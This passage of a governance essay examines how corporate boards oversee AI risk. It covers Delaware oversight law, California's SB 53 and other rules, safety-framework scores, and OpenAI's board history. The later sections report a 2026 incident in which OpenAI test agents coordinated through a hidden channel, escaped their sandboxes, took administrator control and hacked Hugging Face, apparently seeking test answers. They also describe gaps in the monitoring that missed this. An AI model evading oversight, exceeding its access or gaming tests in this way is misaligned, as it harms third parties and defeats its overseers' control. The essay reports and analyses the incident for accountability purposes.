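The argument for such a claim starts with a comparison to Blue Bell, whose board the Delaware Supreme Court expected to monitor food safety because the company made little besides ice cream. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly make little besides AI models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends the comparison to any company that runs its operations through AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. If the agents' risks are central to the business and the company has no process for reporting them to the directors,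 the board may be in the same position as Blue Bell's. AI companies' boards would also find it hard to claim they didn't know the risks, since the companies have published documents about the catastrophes their models might cause.

Judge Glasscock dismissed the SolarWinds suit, but he could imagine an extreme case in which directors would be liable over a business risk even though no law was broken. The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI might be that case, because its harms could be so large. The center also infers from his ruling that a risk can be mission-critical even if no statute covers it. The company would have to depend heavily on whatever might fail, the risk would have to be widespread, and voluntary standards would have to suggest a duty to act. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well, but Glasscock left the question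 open, so applying them to AI is a guess about what a later judge would do.

The main obstacle to holding directors liable is having to prove bad faith. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI leaves this standard unchanged. Directors don't have to understand how a model works, and they aren't liable just because a monitoring system missed something. But they must make a sincere effort to set up such a system and check that it works. A board with a safety committee, regular reports and decent minutes would probably win in court, as Boeing's did in 2026. Much like the reports Zurn refused to treat as red flags in that case, AI companies' safety reports list many known problems and a safeguard for each.

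Shareholders would also have to connect the warning to the harm. Suppose researchers tell a board for two years that its models sometimes deceive users, and then a criminal uses one to attack a power grid. The warning was accurate but concerned a different problem, so it probably wouldn't count under the approach Zurn took to Boeing. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it can be hard to determine why a model behaved as it did. That would make the connection harder to prove even when it exists.

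Matera does identify one kind of warning that directors of AI companies should take seriously, which is evidence that their monitoring has stopped working. A fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise, and so may a gap between what the monitoring system reports and what regulators or whistleblowers have found. AI companies use models to monitor other models, so a board could receive a year of clean reports because the monitoring model had missed the same problems every month. If someone tells the directors this and they keep relying on the reports, a shareholder would have a stronger case against them than one based on a general warning about AI.

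### How a statute could supply what SolarWinds' shareholders lacked

SolarWinds' shareholders lost their lawsuit partly because no law specified how the company had to protect its systems. Directors have less protection when a regulator's rules are central to the business. In September 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the claims proceed against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, who had allegedly failed to set up and maintain systems to oversee compliance with the Food and Drug Administration's rules (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*).

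California has begun to write rules of this kind for AI. Its law SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they test their models for severe risks and decide what to do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its framework, though it's still unclear what counts as a violation.

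A fine of that size is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law could matter more to the directors, because it turns a broken safety promise into lawbreaking. It also makes it more likely that they will hear about one. A company covered by the main duties must give employees who work on severe risks a way to report dangers or violations anonymously. It must share those reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. (If a report accuses a particular director, the company doesn't have to share it with that director.)

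Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before staff use it. In March, the directors receive a researcher's report that the company skipped the test on two models, and they do nothing. In June, someone uses one of those models to make a pathogen. Without SB 53, a judge might call this bad practice, as Glasscock did in the SolarWinds case, where he presumed the directors had ignored warnings about their industry. Under SB 53, the directors would have had written notice of a specific legal violation closely connected to the harm. Shareholders would still have to show that the directors deliberately ignored it, but they would have much better evidence.

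The weakness is that each company writes the rules it must follow. If a company writes that it "may consider" testing a model, instead of promising to test every one, it can skip tests with little risk of breaking its rules. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like this in most companies' frameworks, often in commitments about major decisions such as whether to pause development. Lawyers who want to protect the company and its directors now have a reason to add more of them.

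### What the rules ask of directors themselves

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Both laws require companies to describe their internal governance, but neither requires the board to form a committee, approve the framework or review test results.

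The European Union's AI Act goes further through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), signatories must define who is responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight. The code's safety chapter suggests assigning oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee.

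Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing.

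| Rules | What they ask of the board | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Directors receive employees' safety reports and the company's responses every quarter | In effect since January 2026 | The state attorney general enforces the framework, and employees can sue over the whistleblower rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | No specific task | Takes effect in January 2027 | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
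| EU code, safety chapter | The board or an equivalent body oversees severe risks and hears whether the company manages them adequately | The Act's duties are in force, but signing the code is voluntary | The European Commission |
| White House Accord | An independent committee reviews compliance with the Accord | Voluntary | Nobody |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a joint set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The commitments include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

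The Accord set no dates at first. On December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls.
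- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to check that models behave as their developers intend and don't get into computer systems unexpectedly. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

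Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. A board committee could therefore meet on January 31 to review compliance with standards the company had adopted earlier that day, with no findings yet from an auditor hired a month before. The committee would be checking whether the company had kept its promises to the White House, which is a narrower question than whether its models are dangerous.

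Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force. His agency can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might still bring a case against one that announced an audit and never held it. Open Magazine also reports that the White House is considering making the Accord binding.

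In October the task force also told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The December deadlines don't require companies to tell their directors about these incidents. Bank regulators were much stricter about the year 2000 problem. They expected boards to receive regular reports, and they had examiners who could read them.

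### What twelve companies promised in writing

Stelling and colleagues studied the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100 percent, if the framework met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers divided the scoring between them, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

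The median company scored 18 percent overall and 20 percent on governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. These are the scores of the six companies that later signed the Accord:

| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |

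Only three of the twelve frameworks gave a board risk committee a role in overseeing these risks. Anthropic had the highest governance score but scored just 25 percent on this criterion because its framework didn't designate a committee. Below the board, seven companies scored zero on internal audit and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10 percent or less on escalation, which here includes how a company responds to incidents. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on their rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model.

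Unsolved science explains little of why the governance scores are low. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each point would score 75 percent on governance, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risks. Risk analysis is harder because nobody is sure how to measure things like the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, whereas companies already know how to set up a board committee.

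These scores measure documents and are sensitive to wording. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind overall because its framework made firmer promises. However, AI Lab Watch, a rating that also looked at what the companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped to write the framework of G42, a company that came third. As with cybersecurity disclosures, a board may do more or less than the company writes down. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

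The frameworks have changed since the study, and some had already become weaker. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's limit for cyberattacks. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the scoring ended. The largest change is probably that companies covered by SB 53 can now be fined for breaking promises that were voluntary when they made them.

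### Labs inside larger companies

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the AI lab is one part of a much larger business. Each company's board has legal authority over the lab but also oversees advertising or rockets, and one or two people hold most of the votes that elect its directors.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's attempt to gain a more independent legal structure. Alphabet's board has since gained a risk and compliance committee, which the company agreed to create in 2025 to settle a derivative suit over antitrust law. Alphabet also agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years as part of the settlement.

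Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of Meta, and he controls about 60 percent of the votes. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that investors sued in November 2026 to block a change to Meta's shares, and that the court has set a hearing for January. The investors say the change would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock and still keep control. In its framework, Meta commits to stop developing a model if it can't reduce a catastrophic risk enough. But Stelling and colleagues point out that this applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, so the commitment weakens once a rival has released something equally dangerous.

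SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026. According to earlier filings, Musk held just under 80 percent of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's oversight duty doesn't govern its directors. Since 2025, Texas has let many companies, including listed ones, bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a percentage of the shares that the company chooses, up to 3 percent. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent stake would be worth $30 billion.

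An extra layer of management also makes a warning less likely to reach the board. In the earlier invented example, a board behind three layers of management learned of 19 percent of real threats. With a fourth layer like the others, such as the parent company's executives, it would learn of 12 percent.

Voting control makes it harder for directors to act on the warnings they hear, because a controlling shareholder can replace any director who annoys him. The Accord calls for an independent committee, but the case of Blue Bell's W.J. Rankin showed that a director who looks independent can still find it hard to oppose the person he owes his position to. But a controlling shareholder who believes a warning can delay a product without worrying that other investors will remove him. Adams and Ferreira's model also suggests that he will tell a friendly board more than a strict one. The company's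 response therefore depends heavily on whether the controlling shareholder takes the warning seriously.

### Auditors who report to the board

Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit function that would give directors information that managers hadn't filtered. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls are effective. They work for the company but report directly to the board. Most listed companies and banks already have them for financial and operational risks. At an AI company, the head of audit would propose a yearly plan for the board to approve.

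The auditors could examine three things:

- the models, for example whether tests for dangerous abilities are reliable
- the systems around the models, such as security, monitoring and the response to incidents
- the company's decisions, including who can approve a release and how concerns reach the board.

Checks on models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Checks on decisions are cheaper and stay current longer, because companies change their committees less often than their models. They are also the most relevant to lost warnings. An auditor could take 40 safety concerns that staff raised over a year and trace how far up the company each one went. If ten were serious by the company's own rules and only three reached the directors, the board would know that it can't treat a lack of warnings as a sign of safety.

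Boeing shows why this might help. Its safety committee received many reports, but those reports relied on a safety management system that federal investigators later found inadequate. An auditor who tested the system itself could have warned the committee that the reports were less reliable than they looked.

The proposal has several weaknesses, most of which Gomez and colleagues discuss. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and AI companies want to hire them too. A company could pair an in-house head of audit with outside experts, but everyone who gets access to a model's inner workings is another person a thief could target or bribe. Gomez and colleagues estimate from 2024 figures that the gap between major model releases is roughly 110 days, so an annual audit could miss about three releases. More frequent audits would take more of the safety staff's time.

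Auditors may also struggle to stay independent at a company where a founder strongly influences their careers. Their reports could create a legal problem for the directors, because a written finding that the company is breaking its framework counts as a warning about lawbreaking, and shareholders may later obtain a copy. This gives the board a good reason to fix the problem, but it also gives managers a reason to ask for milder wording. The Accord's external auditors might face similar pressure, since none of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

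### When the harm is larger than the company

Committees and audits can help convince a board that a sound warning is true, but they help less when the board already believes the warning and has too little financial reason to act on it.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1 percent chance this year of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however large the claims against the company, so their expected loss is at most 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. At least $490 billion of the expected harm falls on people outside the company.

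Now suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster and cost $20 billion. It would prevent $250 billion of expected harm but save shareholders at most $5 billion, so a board that counts only their returns would reject it. That board would have to be convinced that the chance of disaster was above 4 percent before it bought the safeguard, which is 50 times the 0.08 percent that would persuade a board that counted everyone's losses.

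In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the "judgment proof" problem, in which people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care. For a company worth $1 trillion, the problem arises only with very large disasters. The company could in principle pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of lawsuits would give its shareholders the right incentive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies may already be exposed to negligence claims, and that their published safety commitments strengthen the case for treating such standards as reasonable care. That could help prevent a large accident, but if the damage were $50 trillion, even a perfect court could collect only 2 percent of it from the company. If the company belonged to a group worth $4 trillion, shareholders would still bear only 8 percent of the expected harm.

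Real boards may care more than this example assumes. A catastrophe would also affect directors and their families, and few directors would be indifferent to it because their personal losses were limited. Many shareholders also own stock in the rest of the market, which the same disaster would hurt, so a safeguard that lowers one company's share price could still benefit their whole portfolios. Delaware law doesn't require directors to consider those portfolios. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that the directors owed diversified investors that duty.

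Competition has the opposite effect, because a board that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model soon may decide that its own $20 billion would prevent very little.

Outsiders also receive most of the benefits of useful AI, such as new medicines, and a board that ignores outsiders may undervalue those benefits too. So the example shows only that the company will spend too little on a safeguard that makes the same product safer, not that an AI company should slow down.

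Since a lawsuit after the disaster can't recover enough, a regulator has to act beforehand. The EU could fine an AI company with a yearly turnover of $100 billion up to $3 billion for leaving out a required precaution, whether or not anything went wrong. Even if a $3 billion fine were certain, avoiding it and saving shareholders the $5 billion wouldn't justify a $20 billion safeguard, but the possibility of having to withdraw a model from Europe might.

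### What public benefit corporation law adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. (xAI was one in Nevada until 2024.) Directors of an ordinary company have wide freedom to spend on safety if they can connect the spending to the company's long-term value, such as by avoiding lawsuits or regulation. That's harder to do when a safeguard costs $20 billion and saves shareholders $5 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They could therefore take the $250 billion into account and buy the safeguard.

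The law doesn't force directors to act on a warning. They meet their duty if they make an informed decision with no personal conflict of interest, and a person of sound judgment could have made the same one. Two boards could therefore hear the same warning, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who balance competing interests wrongly haven't acted in bad faith under the clause that excuses them from damages. A lawsuit would usually aim to change the company's decision rather than make the directors pay.

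Only shareholders can bring that lawsuit. Alone or together, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must also report to them at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee are further checks the companies added themselves. But under the statute, an interest in the company's purpose or conduct doesn't entitle outsiders to any duty from its directors. In the example, the people who would bear $490 billion of the expected harm can't sue to enforce the balance, and the shareholders who can would be paying for the safeguard.

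## OpenAI's board from the 2023 dismissal to the 2026 Hugging Face incident

Few boards have had more legal freedom to act on a safety concern than OpenAI's had in 2023. Its directors ran a nonprofit with no shareholders, so investors couldn't vote them out. That November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had returned to the job and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

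### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The nonprofit controlled a business that had released ChatGPT a year earlier and attracted about $13 billion from Microsoft. Its board had six members, including Altman. On November 17, four of the others removed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*) but giving no examples.

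Examples came out later. Helen Toner, one of the four, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman hadn't told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In 2025 Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. According to Hagey, nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

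Ilya Sutskever, who at the time of the dismissal was OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four directors, gave a deposition in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he admitted relying on secondhand accounts. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussion disappear.

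Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied to Toner that an outside review had already dealt with these questions. The law firm WilmerHale had looked at more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

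The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale found that no dangerous product had prompted the dismissal. Toner complained that the directors couldn't tell whether the safety processes worked, because they couldn't rely on the person describing them. A board can have that problem even when every product is safe. Directors in Adams and Ferreira's model have the same problem.

These directors didn't underrate the warnings they received. They may have given Sutskever's memo too much weight, since they acted on it without hearing the other side.

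### How staff and investors reversed the decision

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. Many of the employees owned shares that they were about to sell in a deal valuing the company at $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, the directors agreed to take Altman back.

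The directors had the legal right to refuse to reinstate Altman, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Toner and Sutskever could have been right about everything and still lost, because they needed the employees' support and the board hadn't shown employees the evidence against Altman, which made it easy to side with him.

Dismissing a chief executive is also one of the most drastic steps a board can take. Tokyo Electric's directors could have waterproofed some buildings without shutting the plant. Similarly, OpenAI's directors might have found a smaller step easier to defend, such as delaying one product until they had checked its safety tests themselves. Since 2025, a committee of directors has had written authority to order such a delay.

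### Who can stop a release

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, which a stake of that size wouldn't normally allow. OpenAI also agreed with California and Delaware that the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. This is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance the two.

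The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety for the whole group. According to Stokel-Walker, the agreement gives it explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. It comes in at the end of a sequence:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation.
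2. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The committee can ask for information, review the decision and stop the release.

A release therefore goes ahead unless the committee objects. The committee can object before there has been an accident or a broken rule, but it has to know that something is wrong, and most of the people who could tell it work for Altman. If the advisory group misses a danger or describes it in mild terms, the committee may never see a reason to object.

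Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that she thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she said of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial reason not to halt a release. If doing so took $50 billion off the company's value, the foundation's stake would fall by $13 billion, leaving it less to spend on charity.

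OpenAI has partly separated the committee from the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is a foundation director and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Some critics think California didn't get enough from the deal. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked the attorney general to revisit it, arguing that the trial was producing evidence of "potential governance failures", according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

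### Christiano's estimate

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, explained his decision on the day his appointment became public. He argued that AI companies may soon automate their own research, which could speed up progress so much that nobody has time to make the resulting systems safe. He also argued that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger is more than theoretical.

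In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the annual risk to rise to an average of about 6 percent in the second and third years. He described them as a rough way to communicate his beliefs, with no precise model behind them. They cover the whole industry and don't show how much of the risk comes from OpenAI.

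He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he was encouraged that other members of the committee took the issue seriously. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

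Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who understands the technology and already believes the warning, so any inaction is less likely to come from ignorance or disbelief. But the bank research suggests that expertise on a board helps less than having somebody with the duty and standing to raise problems. Christiano can't vote on the company's board, and he still depends on staff to tell him what is going wrong. The most serious test of whether staff would report problems had come two months earlier.

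### Eight weeks of signals

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software service. They also used that service to get online, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. There they got into five customer datasets. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

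OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that dates most of the signals.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving messages for one another during training | Nobody, as far as the report shows | Training continued |
| Late May | Got onto the internet without permission | An internal team, which also saw an agent using the message board | The report describes no response |
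| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool alerted responders, who traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the software service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and resumed testing |
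| July 8–13 | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 | OpenAI contacted it on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests, discovered its link to the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. Three days later, a spokesperson said the Safety and Security Committee had "oversight" of the company's review, as quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

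OpenAI's report doesn't say when the committee first learned of the incident. It says teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" once the company understood how serious the problem was. It mentions the committee only in a closing passage on governance, which says the investigation and repairs went through the company's established review process. The committee could therefore have heard on July 20 or several days later. Nothing in the report suggests that the committee knew about the May and June signals before the attack.

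### Where the warnings stopped

The team that saw agents online in late May had the first good chance to raise the alarm, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

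That is hard to reconcile with the events of June 27, when responders had already worked out that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route into the network. A week later the agents' activity caused the same service to fail, yet the people in charge of the response treated the problem mainly as a security hole to close. They closed it, but the agents found another way out within days of the tests restarting. The people deciding whether to restart apparently lacked the information they needed, although others at the company had it.

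The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. They were watching a hacking test in which the agents were supposed to look for weaknesses, so the alert may have looked like part of the test. They also had no earlier break-in to compare it with. OpenAI has since told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If only a few of those incidents did serious harm, staff who let a test continue would nearly always have been right, and each harmless outcome would have made the next alert seem less urgent, as near misses tend to do.

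Stopping the test to look more closely would have cost little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-day pause cost $1 million and a break-in would cost $500 million in damage, legal bills and delayed work. The pause would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 0.2 percentage points. A reduction of that size seems likely, because agents meant to be working alone had set up a channel to coordinate and nobody knew how far they had got. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

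OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have", adding in both that this is with the benefit of hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains none of the employees' own reasoning. This omission matters most for June 27, where the report gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons, whom they consulted, or whether anyone disagreed.

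The outside review doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hardly anyone at OpenAI was making decisions about the agents that week. The review didn't cover the team's observation in May, the alert in June or the July 5 response.

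Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this point in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states are looking into the incident, and Nguyen and colleagues worry that talk of rogue agents will distract investigators from management's decisions. The agents' behaviour still matters, because a company can't prevent what it doesn't understand. OpenAI found, for example, that its training had rewarded some of the cheating and may have made it more common. But to judge the company's oversight, investigators need to know what its people saw and what they decided to do about it.

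### What the committee could have done

The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but doing so would not have prevented the attack, because the model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee also has broader authority over safety procedures and could have insisted on better monitoring during tests, but it would have had to know that the monitoring was limited.

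OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But it didn't use the system on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the incident. Still, a director with no technical knowledge could have found the gap by asking in the spring which activities nobody was monitoring.

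OpenAI has since changed its rules. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

One later event suggests the change is real. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A similar signal in May had not led to a pause. This is the company's own account. Several governments were also watching OpenAI by September, so the pause doesn't show how it would behave once they stop.

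The new rules cover how to alert researchers and managers in more detail than how to alert directors. As OpenAI describes it, the escalation plan will set out which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. OpenAI doesn't mention any requirement to tell the Safety and Security Committee. Boeing, by comparison, aimed to tell its directors about serious safety incidents within 24 hours.

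### Two emails and three dismissals

The signals in May and June got no further than fairly junior staff, but at least one warning reached top executives. On September 29 *The New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed them months before the attack, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, and no new security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the report.

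The reporters saw the emails, so the warning is well documented. The claim that nothing changed comes from employees who spoke anonymously. The warning identified the right weakness, which OpenAI later spent heavily on fixing. It didn't predict an attack on another company, though, and executives at a large AI company presumably get many messages asking for more caution. In their reported reply, the executives discussed the schedule and didn't say the employees were wrong. If the executives accepted the concern and proceeded anyway because of the release date, they were discounting the warning.

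Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wants the board held liable if it does nothing. Under Delaware's oversight duty, the emails would help a lawsuit against the directors only if the directors knew about them, and the published opening of the report doesn't indicate that they did.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

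The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides could be telling the truth. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to control who shares details of its systems, and being independent doesn't entitle an evaluator to every document. The researchers could have sincerely believed that METR needed what they gave it. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what the rules said, and neither side has published enough to establish this.

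By mid-October, OpenAI's staff had read that two colleagues had warned executives without effect, and had seen three others lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with an outsider. Even if the company had sound reasons in every case, some employees may conclude that speaking up is futile or risky, which is usually why people stay silent at work.

California's SB 53 bars large AI companies from retaliating against employees who report certain serious dangers to managers with the authority to investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, although they may be the only outsiders with the expertise to see that a danger is real. A coalition of state attorneys general has separately asked OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition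 Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

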